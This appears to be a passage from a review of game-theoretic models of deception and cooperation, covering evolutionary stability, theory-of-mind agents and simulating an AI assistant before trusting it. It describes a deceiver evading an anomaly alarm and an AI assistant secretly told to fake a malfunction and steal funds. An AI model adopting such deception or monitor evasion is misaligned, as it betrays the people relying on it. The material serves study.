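Heller and Mohlin let skill evolve. Individuals inherit their cognitive level and their preferences, or copy them from someone successful. The lowest level doesn't reduce an individual's payoff, and each higher level reduces it more. Material payoffs alone determine whether a type spreads. Preferences need not match those payoffs, so a merchant may hate cheating even when it would make him richer.

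When individuals of different levels meet, the more sophisticated one has some chance of deceiving the other. If it succeeds, it sees the opponent's preferences and can make the opponent believe anything about the deceiver's next move. The opponent then chooses the action it prefers given that false belief. If the deception fails, or if both have the same level, each sees the other's preferences correctly, and they play an equilibrium of the game defined by those preferences.

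Heller and Mohlin prove that, in almost all games, only efficient outcomes, which give the players the highest total payoff, can be stable. In the giving game, the efficient outcome is mutual cooperation. The result is surprising at first, because a player earns more by defecting whatever the partner does.

The economist Arthur Robson explained why in 1990 with an argument called the secret handshake. In a population of defectors playing the giving game with b = 3 and c = 1, everyone earns 0. Suppose a few newcomers arrive who give one another a signal that the residents don't notice. They cooperate with anyone who gives the signal and defect against everyone else, so they earn 0 with residents but 2 with one another. As long as signaling barely reduces their payoff, they earn more on average than the residents and spread.

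However, signals can be imitated. In *Cooperation, Secret Handshakes, and Imitation in the Prisoners' Dilemma*, Wiseman and Yilankaya start with the same kind of newcomers and a signal that may lower the sender's payoff. They show that a further wave can exploit these newcomers by copying the handshake without cooperating. An imitator earns 3 from each newcomer it fools, more than the 2 that honest handshakers earn from each other. Cooperation can therefore rise and collapse repeatedly.

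Agents in Heller and Mohlin's model recognise one another by their actual preferences, which they cannot disguise from others of their own level. Suppose that the most sophisticated residents of a population defect against one another. A newcomer of the same level could behave exactly as they do towards every resident but cooperate with other newcomers like itself. Nobody is sophisticated enough to deceive it, so it would lose nothing against the residents and gain whenever it met another newcomer, which means the resident population is not stable.

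A similar argument applies at lower levels, so every type in a stable population must cooperate with its own kind. A mixture of two types that cooperate internally but defect against each other is not stable either, because whichever type became slightly more common would meet its own kind more often, earn more and become more common still. In a stable population, everyone must therefore cooperate with everyone else.

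Heller and Mohlin have shown that nothing except cooperation can be stable in the giving game, but cooperation might not be stable either.

### The effective cost of deception

Once everyone cooperates, sophistication lowers fitness and brings no advantage, so less sophisticated individuals who cooperate just as reliably will replace more sophisticated ones. A stable cooperative population in Heller and Mohlin's main model therefore consists entirely of individuals at the lowest level of sophistication. Their preferences lead them to cooperate with one another but punish anyone they can see intends to defect.

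Such a population is an obvious target for someone cleverer. Heller and Mohlin use the effective cost of deception to measure how well protected it is. They divide the cost of each higher level by its chance of deceiving someone at the lowest level, and take the smallest ratio. Cooperation can be stable only if this ratio is at least as large as the gain from defecting against a cooperator.

That gain is 1 in the giving game with b = 3 and c = 1. Suppose the next level up subtracts 0.3 from an individual's payoff and lets it deceive its victims half the time. The individual gains 0.5 per meeting on average from deception, which leaves it 0.2 better off than the residents, so the higher level spreads. The ratio is 0.3/0.5, or 0.6, which is below 1. If the level subtracts 0.6 instead, the ratio is 1.2, the individual is 0.1 worse off than the residents, and cooperation survives.

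Making modest skill costly may not be enough, because cooperation depends on the smallest ratio. Suppose the second level costs 0.6 and works half the time, while a third level costs 0.9 and works 95% of the time. The third level's ratio is about 0.95, so cooperation fails, although it would look safe to anyone who checked only the second level, whose ratio is 1.2.

Heller and Mohlin's deceivers, unlike McNally and Jackson's, also have the advantage of knowing whether a deception has worked before they choose what to do. If the victim has seen through them, they cooperate and get the usual benefit. McNally and Jackson's deceivers defect regardless and lose b whenever the deception fails. The difference is large at McNally and Jackson's payoffs, where defecting against a cooperator gains 0.5.

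| Deceiver obtains cooperation by deceit | Highest cost at which deceivers invade, McNally and Jackson | Highest cost at which deceivers invade, Heller and Mohlin |
|---|---|---|
| 84% of the time | 0.26 | 0.42 |
| 60% of the time | never invade | 0.30 |

So a deceiver who can tell when a victim has seen through it is dangerous even if its lies often fail. If the merchant notices the café owner reaching for her scale and tops up the underfilled bag in time, the merchant needs much less skill at the other parts of deception.

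### How much rests on the assumptions

Stable cooperation depends mostly on the assumption that players of equal cognitive capacity can read each other's preferences. This makes the handshake impossible to forge and lets the residents identify and punish unsophisticated defectors. Heller and Mohlin relaxed the assumption by letting each undeceived player see the other's type with some probability and otherwise learn nothing. In games like the prisoner's dilemma, if that probability is even slightly below one, no population is stable, cooperative or otherwise, however great the burden of deception.

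That is a serious weakness, because nobody reads a trading partner perfectly. Heller and Mohlin use a demanding test, which a population fails if any small group of newcomers, whatever their preferences, could do better than the residents. A population that fails might still cooperate most of the time, so the result is not quite a prediction that cooperation will collapse. They suggest that a weaker notion of stability, or a study of how populations change over time, would suit such cases better.

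They justify using a single trait for both deceiving and detecting deception by arguing that both draw on theory of mind. The link need not be perfect, since their conclusions still hold if a less sophisticated individual sometimes deceives a more sophisticated one, as long as this is rare enough. But they leave open what happens if the two abilities vary independently. A population whose members could easily become good at detecting deception, without also becoming better at deceiving, would presumably be easier to protect than the one they describe.

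Heller and Mohlin also assume that a deceiver can persuade its victims that it will do something nobody in the population has ever done, and that victims never learn from having believed such a story. They defend this by arguing that every liar tells a different story, so no victim hears the same one often enough to become suspicious. McNally and Jackson assume nearly the opposite, that victims learn. Heller and Mohlin's assumption biases their model against cooperation, and they conjecture that their cooperative populations would also withstand a weaker kind of deception.

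The assumption that capacity is costly looks more doubtful. Heller and Mohlin argue that brain tissue uses a lot of energy and that learning to deceive takes time away from learning other things. Both reasons are sound for a skill that is useful only for deceiving, but if the skill has other uses, their benefits should be subtracted from its cost. If a merchant's insight into his customers already pays for itself in honest sales, using it to cheat them could cost him almost nothing extra, even though the insight was expensive to acquire. Heller and Mohlin study one game at a time and acknowledge that individuals who play many different games may not all end up at the same cognitive level.

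The efficiency result also requires a game in which players can gain by cooperating. In rock-paper-scissors, where one player's win is the other's loss, different cognitive levels can coexist because better deceivers win more often but give up more payoff for their skill. Heller and Mohlin construct a stable population in which nearly everyone gives up 1 unit of payoff for the ability to beat a few simpler opponents. They play almost all their matches against equals and break even in those, so they recover almost none of the payoff they gave up.

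### A population that stays clever

In the main model, cooperators can't protect themselves by becoming harder to fool, because individuals who cooperated without taking on that burden would outcompete them. Heller and Mohlin remove this obstacle in an extension where preferences can depend on the opponent's type as well as both players' actions. Residents can then cooperate with their own type and punish all others, including simpler individuals who would have cooperated.

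In the giving game, the gain from defecting is 1. The second level costs 0.3 and deceives the first level half the time, so cooperation at the first level is not stable. Suppose the third level costs 1.5 and deceives the second level 90% of the time, and no higher level does better. Moving from the second level to the third then adds 1.2 to the cost, and the ratio is 1.2/0.9, or about 1.33. This exceeds the gain of 1, so a population that stays at the second level can cooperate stably. Each member earns 2 − 0.3 = 1.7, which is less than simple cooperators would earn if nobody could deceive them, but much better than nothing.

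Greater capacity protects cooperation here because the same capacity lets agents both detect and deceive, and reaching the next level requires a large sacrifice. Members stay clever only because their neighbours exclude anyone who isn't. In games with more than two options, however, efficiency is no longer guaranteed. If deceiving the residents requires a large enough sacrifice, the residents can keep almost any arrangement in place by punishing everyone who departs from it, even if all would be better off with a different one.

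Preferences of this kind can also support exploitation. Heller and Mohlin describe a contest in which two peaceful players earn 1 each, two aggressive players earn nothing, and an aggressive player who meets a peaceful one gains something extra at the peaceful player's expense. If the aggressor gains more than the victim loses, several levels can coexist. Members of each level are peaceful towards one another, but they act aggressively towards members of lower levels, whom they deceive into being peaceful.

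### What follows when deception becomes cheap

Heller and Mohlin's main model has no stable population in the prisoner's dilemma if the effective cost of deception is below the gain from defecting. They conjecture that such populations cycle. At first, nearly everyone is naive and cooperative, which makes deception profitable. Several cognitive levels then coexist and cooperation declines, until the population becomes naive again and the cycle repeats.

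They did not work this out formally, but they point to a related case, handshakes, where Wiseman and Yilankaya show that cooperation still occurs for a positive fraction of the time as mutations become extremely rare. Easy deception therefore need not lead to permanent defection, but the theorem does not establish how large that fraction is.

In McNally and Jackson's model, cooperation can collapse even if victims get better at detecting deception as fast as it spreads. With the values in the table of mixtures, lowering d steadily increases the share of deceivers. Once d is below 0.05, a tenth of what an agent gives up to cooperate, deceivers earn more than cooperators in every possible mixture, so they take over, and open defectors then replace them.

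*Information-theoretic models of deception* simulates agents in a repeated prisoner's dilemma who could either hide information from others or corrupt it, as a way to study fake news. In the simulations, the cost of these deceptions strongly affected whether deception could establish itself and whether populations that benefited from it persisted.

*The evolution of deception* reports a larger set of simulations based on a public goods game, a social dilemma played in groups. Each member of a group of five can pay into a pool, which is tripled and split equally among all five, whether or not they paid. The population of 100 also includes agents who stay out of the game and agents who pay to punish open defectors. Without deception, contributors of all kinds made up 99% of the population in the long run. When the researchers added deceivers, who could not be punished, contributors fell to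 19% and free-riders rose to 62%.

In the simulations, deception also takes over as deceivers' communicative skill approaches its maximum, even with the best policing available. This result is partly built into the model, because the effort of deceiving and the penalties from investigators both shrink in proportion as skill rises, so a perfectly skilled deceiver faces neither. Deceiving also gets easier as trust rises, and trust is calculated from the share of agents who are not *open* defectors. A population full of deceivers is therefore as trusting as one full of honest contributors, which removes the check on deception that allowed coexistence in McNally and Jackson's model.

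### Catching open cheats can help hidden ones

Better detection is the natural remedy, but its effect depends on which cheats it detects. In *Costly hide and seek pays*, Szolnoki and Perc (2014) placed conditional cooperators, open defectors and deceivers on a square grid, where each plays with four neighbours and tends to imitate those who do better. Cooperators recognise open defectors with some probability but never recognise deceivers, who give up some of their payoff to stay hidden.

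The three types can displace one another in a cycle on the grid, as in rock-paper-scissors. Cooperators displace open defectors if they recognise them often enough, open defectors displace deceivers because they avoid the burden of a disguise, and deceivers displace cooperators. The grid helps cooperators because they form clusters and trade mostly with one another. McNally and Jackson's fully mixed population ended in open defection, but on the grid cooperators can recover.

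This circular pattern produces some odd results. In one set of runs, cooperators became much better at recognising open defectors but hardly increased in number. Open defectors, the deceivers' main rivals, declined, and deceivers replaced them. In another set, raising the cost of deception at first increased the share of deceivers, because the open defectors who exploited them died out. Only after that did a higher cost harm deceivers, as expected. When both detection and the cost of deception were high enough, only cooperators survived.

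In the simulations in *The evolution of deception*, contributors stayed at about 20% of the population when one group of agents investigated deceivers and another punished open defectors. They recovered to 77% only when the same agents did both jobs, case by case, and everyone always copied more successful behaviour. With somewhat less reliable copying, the share was 28%. Pursuing only one kind of cheat seems to let the other persist, but combining the two jobs is a fragile remedy because it depends so heavily on how reliably agents copy one another.

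### Truth-tellers and investigators

Hartvigsen (2026), in *The Evolution of Lying in a Spatially-Explicit Prisoner's Dilemma Model*, provides a way to examine whether cooperation would benefit if the population started out more honest. Each of 1,600 individuals on a grid had a probability of telling the truth about its last move, and this probability could rise or fall over the generations. Individuals asked each neighbour for its last move and then played the move it reported, so a defector that claimed to have cooperated would receive cooperation.

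Under the same rules, populations that began with equal numbers of cooperators and defectors settled into one of two stable outcomes, depending on how honest they were at the start. If everyone initially told the truth at least 75% of the time, truthful cooperators took over and earned an average of 24 points a round. If they did so less than about 70% of the time, lying defectors took over and earned 20.

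The score of 20 is suspiciously high for a society of liars, since defectors who never fooled one another would have earned only 8. Hartvigsen's liars do so well because each keeps believing its neighbours' lies and cooperating, even while lying to them. Real victims would surely stop listening long before everyone was lying, as they do in McNally and Jackson's model. The threshold may therefore be a poor guide to any real population, but the dependence on starting conditions is easier to believe, because honest reports are worth more where most reports are honest.

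*Network Topology Shapes AI Intervention Effectiveness on Deception* (Song, Sarkadi and Han, 2026) examines whether adding permanently honest agents to a population reduces deception. Its 900 simulated agents could deceive, tell the truth, or tell the truth and also give up some payoff to investigate others. With the payoffs used in the main experiments, a deceiver gains 0.1 from a truth-teller and loses 0.15 to an investigator. When an investigator meets a truth-teller, the investigator loses 0.25 for checks that turned up nothing, and the truth-teller gains 0.25 because the payoffs measure relative advantage. Here too, each strategy therefore beats one of the other two and loses to the third.

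The researchers then fixed some agents' behaviour permanently and measured what the remaining, adaptable agents did.

| Network | Highest share of deceivers, with fixed truth-tellers | Highest share of truth-tellers, with fixed investigators |
|---|---|---|
| Square grid | 85%, when 13% of agents were fixed | 66%, when 29% were fixed |
| Everyone connected | 70%, when 30% were fixed | 80%, when 20% were fixed |
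| A few highly connected agents | 89%, when 2% were fixed | 74%, when 1% were fixed |

Permanent truth-tellers made matters worse by giving deceivers victims who never changed their behaviour, however often they were exploited. Permanent investigators helped by making deception less rewarding, and the adaptable agents benefited from this protection without having to provide it themselves. Both effects weakened once the number of permanent agents passed the peaks in the table. In networks where a few agents have many connections, one or two permanent agents in a hundred were enough for a large effect.

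The payoffs limit how far these results apply to cooperation. The game is zero-sum, and two truth-tellers who meet earn nothing. Because honest dealing produces no mutual gains, the simulations can show how deception spreads but not whether a profitable relationship would restrain it. Song and colleagues also assume that investigators are never wrong. They describe the fixed agents as AI systems, but these agents differ from the others only in never changing their strategy, and have no advantage in reasoning, memory or detection.

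At the payoffs Song and colleagues chose, their formula makes a higher "exposure penalty" *reduce* what a deceiver loses to an investigator. Setting the penalty at 0.4 lowers the loss from 0.15 to 0.09. They report that raising the penalty did not stop the cycles or stabilise truth-telling, but this does not show that harsher exposure fails to deter.

The contrast between truth-tellers and investigators is more convincing, because it follows from a simple feature that the other models share. Deceivers can gain by exploiting an honest agent who never checks, but checking changes how much they gain. Checking also uses resources, so an agent who leaves it to others does better as long as the others keep checking. In Song and colleagues' simulations, the investigators that kept deception low were the ones that could not choose to stop checking.

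## Does understanding other minds make better partners or better deceivers?

In the evolutionary models, cognitive capacity is a number that sets how often a trick works, and the agents don't reason about what others want or believe. Other researchers have simulated agents that do. Some of these agents use theory of mind to find trustworthy partners and others use it to give others false beliefs, but both rely on much the same inference.

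### A partner that cooperates with its own kind

Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues call their agent the Bayesian Reciprocator. It chooses its actions by a utility function, a formula that scores each outcome by how much the agent wants it:

U_i = R_i + Σ B_ij × R_j

Here R_i is the agent's own payoff, R_j is the payoff of another player j, and B_ij is the agent's belief, from 0 to 1, that j has the same utility function. The sum runs over all the other players. The agent values a partner's payoff as much as its own if it is certain that they share a utility function, and ignores that payoff if it is certain that they don't.

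In the giving game with b = 3 and c = 1, giving changes the agent's utility by 3B − 1, so the agent gives when B is above one third.

Suppose the café owner is a Reciprocator and has never dealt with the merchant before. A Reciprocator starts with a 50% belief that a stranger is also a Reciprocator and divides the rest equally among the other types it knows. Here these are selfish players, who value only their own payoff, and altruists, who value everyone's equally, so each gets 25%. All types sometimes make mistakes, so with an error rate of 2.5%, the model assigns a probability of 97.5% to the act a type would choose and 1.25% to the alternative.

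The merchant shorts the first bag. A selfish merchant would do this with probability 97.5%, but a Reciprocator or an altruist would do it only by mistake, with probability 1.25%. She multiplies her starting belief in each type by that type's probability of shorting the bag, which gives 0.5 × 0.0125 = 0.00625 for a Reciprocator, 0.25 × 0.0125 = 0.003125 for an altruist and 0.25 × 0.975 = 0.24375 for a selfish merchant. Dividing each result by their total, 0.253, gives her new beliefs. She now thinks there is a 96% chance that he is selfish and a 2.5% chance that he is a Reciprocator like her, so she stops paying.

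### Telling a justified refusal from a selfish one

Now suppose that she accidentally failed to pay him the week before, and both of them know that she didn't pay. Anyone who had seen only that would be 96% sure that she was selfish. If the merchant is a Reciprocator, he thinks so too, and he will underfill the bag on purpose. A selfish merchant would do the same, so she can conclude from the light bag only that he is probably not an altruist.

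| What the merchant does | Belief that he is a Reciprocator | Selfish | Altruist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fills the first bag | 66% | 0.4% | 33% |
| Shorts the first bag | 2.5% | 96% | 1.2% |
| Shorts the bag after she failed to pay | 66% | 33% | 0.4% |
| Fills the bag after she failed to pay | 2.5% | 1.2% | 96% |

At 66%, she keeps paying. Her next payment raises his belief that she is a Reciprocator back to 50%, and he starts filling the bags again. If she had considered only what he wanted, and not what he believed about her, she would have taken his refusal for selfishness, and one forgotten payment would have ended the relationship.

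Each agent's beliefs about the other depend on what it thinks the other believes about it, and so on without end. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues avoid this regress by having each pair of agents assume that they have seen the same events and both know it. Each agent works out what an outsider would conclude from those events and takes that to be what the other believes.

In the last row of the table, a merchant who keeps serving a customer who cheated him looks like an altruist. A Reciprocator values only its own type, so by the formula, she would stop paying him.

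### How Reciprocators fare in evolution

Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues then let Reciprocators, selfish players and altruists compete in populations of ten. The costs, benefits and number of options changed with every decision, so no agent could succeed by following a rule made for one game.

When pairs interacted in private, selfish players did best if each pair met only once or twice. With three or more meetings, Reciprocators were the most common type. In relationships of nine rounds, they outcompeted selfish players as long as fewer than 30% of actions were mistakes. More frequent errors required longer relationships, because agents needed more evidence to recognise one another. In the ordinary repeated prisoner's dilemma, simple cooperative strategies such as tit for tat, which copies the partner's last move, broke down once more than 10% of actions went wrong. Reciprocators still prevailed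 at two to three times that rate.

In another set of simulations, no pair met twice, but everyone saw some share of the others' actions. Selfish players prevailed when that share was low, and Reciprocators when it was high. Watching others also made altruists easier to identify, since they kept giving to players everyone knew were selfish. Cooperation survived even when more than 20% of actions were mistakes, as long as enough actions were public.

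As with private reputations, errors of perception did much more damage. Even when every action was public, selfish players took over once agents misperceived 7.5% of what they saw. When one agent misperceives something, both still assume they saw the same thing, so the shortcut that avoided the regress misleads them both.

These results are good evidence that theory of mind can support cooperation, but the rivals were fairly easy to figure out. A selfish player chose whatever had the highest payoff in the current round and never built up a good reputation to exploit later. In every tournament, the Reciprocator also started by assigning some probability to each type of player it could meet.

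The formulas imply that a merchant could exploit the café owner if he were of a type she had not considered. Suppose he alternates full and light bags, starting with a full one. A full bag is 78 times as likely to come from a Reciprocator as from a selfish merchant, and a light bag is 78 times as likely to come from a selfish one. The two cancel, so after each pair of bags she is back to her starting belief of 50% that he is a Reciprocator, which is enough for her to keep paying. She updates correctly after every bag, but none of her hypotheses describes a merchant who alternates. He averages 2.5 a week and she averages 0.5, whereas honest dealing would earn them 2 each.

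### How a deeper reasoner exploits a shallower one

*ℵ-IPOMDP* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when only one of two agents can represent the other's thinking. It measures this ability by depth of mentalising, which counts layers of beliefs about beliefs. An agent at depth −1 only reacts to what happens. An agent at depth 0 infers what a reactive partner wants. An agent at depth 1 models a depth-0 partner, including what that partner believes about the agent, and each further level adds another layer.

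An agent in this hierarchy cannot correctly model one that reasons at a deeper level. To predict a merchant who has a complete model of her reasoning, the café owner would need a model of him that contains her own reasoning, including the conclusion she has not yet reached. If she reasoned one level deeper, she still could not model a merchant who reasoned one level deeper than that. More evidence would not help, because none of the hypotheses she is considering is true.

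Alon and colleagues show how a deeper agent can use this in a repeated ultimatum game. In each of twelve rounds, a sender offers the receiver a share of one unit of money. If the receiver refuses, both get nothing. The receiver has depth 0 and knows of two kinds of sender. The first kind bargains, starting with an offer near zero, then raising its offer after a refusal and lowering it after an acceptance. The receiver should refuse its low offers until they improve. The second kind makes random offers whatever the receiver does, so the receiver should accept any offer.

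A depth-1 sender can work all this out by simulating the receiver. It opens with a fairly generous offer that a bargainer would be very unlikely to make, so the receiver concludes that the sender is random. The sender then cuts its offers sharply. The receiver keeps accepting, because a random sender is as likely to produce a run of low offers as any other sequence. On average, the sender kept 40% to 70% more than the receiver expected, depending on the smallest share the sender was willing to keep for itself.

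The sender hid none of its offers. If detection means noticing that someone is cheating, p can be close to zero even when the victim sees every move. But the sender also knew things about its victim that few real swindlers know, including her starting beliefs and how often she chose at random.

An opponent with one more level of depth can reverse the advantage. In a zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is the other's loss, a depth-1 player bluffed a depth-0 opponent about which payoff table applied. A depth-2 opponent recognized the bluff and used it to win points from the bluffer, who attributed the opponent's unexpected moves to chance.

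### An alarm for behaviour that makes no sense

A victim who cannot understand a deception may still notice that something is wrong. Alon and colleagues compare this to ants guarding a colony against a parasite that looks like an ant. The guards don't need to understand the disguise if they can see that the newcomer eats but never works.

Their receiver simulates 200 sequences of offers for each type of sender it knows, and works out what it would have earned from each. It then checks whether the real offers have the statistical pattern that the type would produce, and whether its total earnings fall within the simulated range. For bargaining senders, it checks the pattern by running the offers through an ordinary file-compression program, since a repetitive sequence compresses much better than a varied one. The receiver permanently rules out any type that fails either check.

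Once the receiver has ruled out every type, it concludes that it cannot model the sender and refuses all further offers, so both players get nothing for the rest of the game. The threat works because the sender can simulate the receiver and foresee that greed will lead to this refusal, which a less sophisticated sender would not foresee.

In the setting that Alon and colleagues illustrate, the alarm cut the ratio of the sender's earnings to the receiver's by more than 40%, but reducing inequality did not always leave the receiver better off. Without the alarm, a deceived receiver earned about 0.1 per round. The best alarm settings doubled this when the sender was willing to keep as little as a tenth of the money. When the sender insisted on half, the receiver usually earned less than 0.1 because the alarm soon ended the dealings. Only the loosest settings tested left the receiver better off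 against such a sender.

False alarms are a serious problem. A receiver who accepts every offer from a truly random sender should earn 0.5 per round. Even the loosest alarm settings reduced this to about 0.4, and under the strictest settings the receiver almost always ended up rejecting an innocent sender. The alarm can also go off when the receiver earns *more* than expected, so the receiver may punish an unusually generous partner too.

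The deceiver also adapted, varying its offers to look more random and being generous just often enough to keep the receiver's earnings within the expected range. It never revealed what it was, but maintaining the deception now cost it money. The mechanism thus limits how much a deceiver can take, but does not make it honest.

### Seeing strategy where there is none

Deeper reasoning is an alternative to an alarm as a defence, but it can also mislead. Alon, Schulz and colleagues (2024), in *(Mal)adaptive Mentalizing in the Cognitive Hierarchy, and Its Link to Paranoia*, gave the receiver depth 2 in a similar ultimatum game. This worked well against a depth-1 sender. The receiver recognised the sender's fake randomness and pretended to be harder to please than it was, and some senders improved their offers.

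The same receiver did worse with simpler partners. Because it allowed for schemers pretending to be random, it needed about five rounds to recognise a truly random sender, while a depth-0 receiver needed about two. It lost more by misjudging bargaining senders. Their low opening offers did not look like a schemer's, and its only other hypothesis was randomness, so it accepted most of what they offered. Since a bargainer raises its offer only after a refusal, the receiver never saw the evidence that would have corrected it.

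Alon and colleagues propose that paranoia may arise in this way, from too much strategic reasoning rather than too little theory of mind. Their simulations show that such a mistake is possible, but they involved no patients. The overly sophisticated receiver also gave in and accepted bad terms, so the simulations don't show suspicion destroying cooperation. The same suspicion could well end a relationship with a partner who needs trust, as the merchant does, but testing that would require a different experiment.

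Much of the trouble comes from the depth-2 receiver's rigid assumption that any non-random sender was exactly one level below it. An agent that also considered simpler partners, and adjusted its estimate as it learned, should make this mistake less often.

### What each further level gains

Agents in *How much does it help to know what she knows you know?* (2013), by de Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij, can make that adjustment. A zero-order agent expects its opponent to keep behaving as before. A first-order agent predicts what a zero-order agent would do in the opponent's position, and each higher order adds another step of this reasoning. Agents track which order has predicted correctly and can play as if they were of a lower order than they are.

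The agents played rock-paper-scissors, two five-move versions of it, and a bidding game that required planning over several rounds. All four games were zero-sum, so they test only whether theory of mind helps an agent compete. In most conditions, first-order agents clearly beat zero-order agents, and second-order agents clearly beat first-order agents. Third-order agents had only a slight advantage over second-order opponents, and a fourth order added almost nothing. Agents more than one order ahead of their opponent did about as well as agents one order ahead.

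De Weerd and colleagues attribute this to how the weaker player reacts. As a third-order agent and a second-order agent learn about each other, both gradually move up to second-order play. The second-order agent's predictions then all fail, so it loses confidence and returns to the simplest play. When the third-order agent tries to exploit this, its opponent recognises what it is doing and moves up again. This constant switching makes the weaker player hard to predict, even though it never understands the stronger one. Weighing bags at random protects the café owner in the same way.

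Remembering the opponent's past moves well was also more useful than theory of mind in rock-paper-scissors, though not in the bidding game. De Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij (2022), in *Higher-order theory of mind is especially useful in unpredictable negotiations*, likewise found that theory of mind helped little in predictable settings and more in changing ones. The returns to theory of mind may therefore diminish later in real social life than in a parlour game.

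Negotiation is a better test of both uses, because the parties can create value together while competing over how to divide it. In *Negotiating with other minds* (2015), de Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij had two agents trade coloured chips they needed to cross a board. Neither agent knew the other's destination, and long negotiations lowered both scores.

The best pairs of zero-order agents gained more than 400 points between them, more than any pair of second-order agents. But they faced a social dilemma much like the prisoner's dilemma, because each agent could get a larger share by adjusting its offers more slowly than the other, and if neither adjusted at all, the negotiation failed.

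A first-order agent prevented this failure by taking its partner's goals into account, but a stubborn zero-order partner then took most of the gains, so understanding the other side helped the agent cooperate but weakened its bargaining. Second-order agents did better than first-order ones, partly by making offers they expected the other side to refuse, to prompt a counteroffer they wanted. Two second-order agents split the gains fairly evenly. Theory of mind did not directly increase the total gains, but it removed the dilemma when both agents had enough of it, because the way of bargaining that was best for each was then also best for the pair.

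De Weerd and colleagues also describe a model by Devaine, Hollard and Daunizeau in which the orders of theory of mind that survived depended on the game. In competitive hide-and-seek, only the agents with the highest order survived. In a game where players wanted to coordinate but preferred different outcomes, the population settled at two-thirds second-order agents and one-third first-order agents.

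Agents that behave cooperatively can still do poorly if they don't understand their partners. *Mind or Message?* (2026) reports 160 negotiations between language-model agents, which nearly always reached agreement but lost 20.5% of the available value. In 76.6% of deals, they missed an issue on which both sides wanted exactly the same thing. Their estimates of a partner's preferences shifted with their own stakes, even when nothing about the partner had changed.

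### Depth, shared evidence and values

In the ultimatum game, a deceiver needs a higher level of theory of mind than its victim, so raising everyone by one level would leave its advantage unchanged. But results from the competitive games suggest that the same gap gives a smaller advantage between sophisticated players than between simple ones. If this holds more widely, victims with very little theory of mind are in the most danger, and raising them by a level or two would protect them more than the same improvement would help an already capable deceiver. However, these games have only a handful of moves and no conversation, and a deceiver who can talk has many more ways to mislead.

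Shared observation helps Reciprocators find one another and see how a partner treats people who have nothing to offer. It protects them less against a deceiver whose type they have never considered. The receiver in the ultimatum game and the café owner dealing with the alternating merchant both had perfect information about their partners' actions but misjudged the reasons for them.

How an agent uses its understanding of a partner depends on its utility function. The depth-1 sender maximized only its own reward, so it used its model of the receiver to take more. Suppose a merchant has the same skill but values payoffs as a Reciprocator does, weighting the café owner's payoff by B, his confidence that she is like him. If she pays him 3 in the giving game, underfilling her bag is worth 3 − B to him, because she ends up with −1, and filling it is worth 2 + 2B. Once B is more than one-third,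 he prefers to be honest even if she could never catch him.

The same values restrain him less in the ultimatum game, where an accepted offer divides a fixed sum. If he offers her a share a and she accepts, his utility is (1 − a) + B × a, or 1 − (1 − B)a. He still prefers the smallest share she will accept, unless he is certain of her. At B = 0.9, he would gain from tricking her into accepting less, but only a tenth as much as a selfish sender would.

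## What changes when one agent can simulate another before dealing with it?

The receiver in the ultimatum game had to infer what kind of sender it faced from the offers it saw. If the other party is a program, a more direct method may be to run a copy of it and see what it does. Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023), in *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*, analyse what happens to trust when one party can simulate the other but must give up some of its payoff to do so.

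In the main example, Alice has $100,000 in an account that pays no interest. A company called Bobble offers her an AI assistant to manage the money. If the assistant cooperates, it makes a profit of $50,000, which Alice and Bobble split evenly. But Bobble may have instructed it to fake a malfunction and take the whole $150,000. The gains and losses, in thousands of dollars, are as follows.

| | Assistant cooperates | Assistant defects |
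|---|---|---|
| Alice trusts | Alice 25, Bobble 25 | Alice −100, Bobble 150 |
| Alice walks away | 0 each | 0 each |

Without simulation, the deal fails. Alice can trust the assistant without losing on average if it defects no more than one time in five, because four gains of 25 offset one loss of 100. But if there is any chance that she will trust it, Bobble does better by having it defect, so she walks away. The two deal only once, so Bobble also has no future business to lose by having it defect.

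### Checking the numbers

Suppose Bobble now shares the assistant's code, and Alice can pay a programmer $7,000 to simulate it. The simulation shows exactly what the assistant will do, so Alice trusts the assistant if it will cooperate and walks away if it won't. Kovařík and colleagues assume that the assistant doesn't know whether anyone has simulated it, or at least can't act on that knowledge.

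Alice cannot plan to simulate every time, because Bobble would then always cooperate and she could save $7,000 by trusting it without simulating. But that would tempt Bobble to defect. In an equilibrium with trust, both must choose between their options at random, with probabilities that leave the other with no preference.

If the assistant defects with probability q, Alice's expected gain from trusting it blindly, in thousands of dollars, is 25(1 − q) − 100q. If she simulates it first, her expected gain is 25(1 − q) − 7, because she avoids the loss but pays the programmer. The two are equal when 100q = 7, so q is 7%. Her expected gain is then 25 × 0.93 − 7 = 16.25, or $16,250.

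Bobble gets $25,000 by cooperating, whether or not she simulates it. If it defects, it gets $150,000 if she trusts blindly and nothing if she simulates. Both options have an expected payoff of $25,000 when she trusts blindly with probability 25/150, or 1/6, so she must simulate with probability 5/6.

The detection probability is therefore 5/6, and the assistant successfully robs Alice in only about 1.2% of cases, when it defects and she hasn't simulated it. Simulation makes trust possible but, like repeated dealing, doesn't guarantee it, because the old outcome can still occur. If Bobble defects more than 72% of the time, Alice would be paying $7,000 for less than a 28% chance of gaining $25,000, so she does better to walk away without simulating.

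### What a lower price changes

Alice doesn't simulate more often when simulating costs less. The same calculation at other prices gives these results.

| Simulation cost | Assistant defects | Alice simulates | Alice's expected gain | Bobble's expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 1% | 5/6 of the time | $23,750 | $25,000 |
| $7,000 | 7% | 5/6 of the time | $16,250 | $25,000 |
| $15,000 | 15% | 5/6 of the time | $6,250 | $25,000 |
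| $20,000 | 20% | 5/6 of the time | $0 | $25,000 |

Alice has to simulate just often enough to keep Bobble indifferent between cooperating and defecting. If she simulated any more often, Bobble would never defect and she would have no reason to simulate. Bobble doesn't pay for the simulation, so its cost doesn't affect how often she runs it. The cost does affect how often Bobble defects, because Alice pays it and Bobble has to keep her indifferent about simulating. When a simulation costs only $1,000, she would run one to guard against even a 2% risk of defection, so Bobble has to defect less often than that. Kovařík and colleagues prove that this pattern is general. A change in the simulation cost alters only the simulated party's behaviour, except at a limited number of prices where the equilibrium jumps.

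Alice would simulate Bobble more often if Bobble had more to gain by defecting. If defecting brought Bobble $250,000, Alice would have to simulate nine times in ten.

The table also shows that Bobble has a strong interest in getting the simulation cost below $20,000, because Alice won't deal at all above that price. Any further saving goes entirely to Alice.

### When simulation helps, and whom

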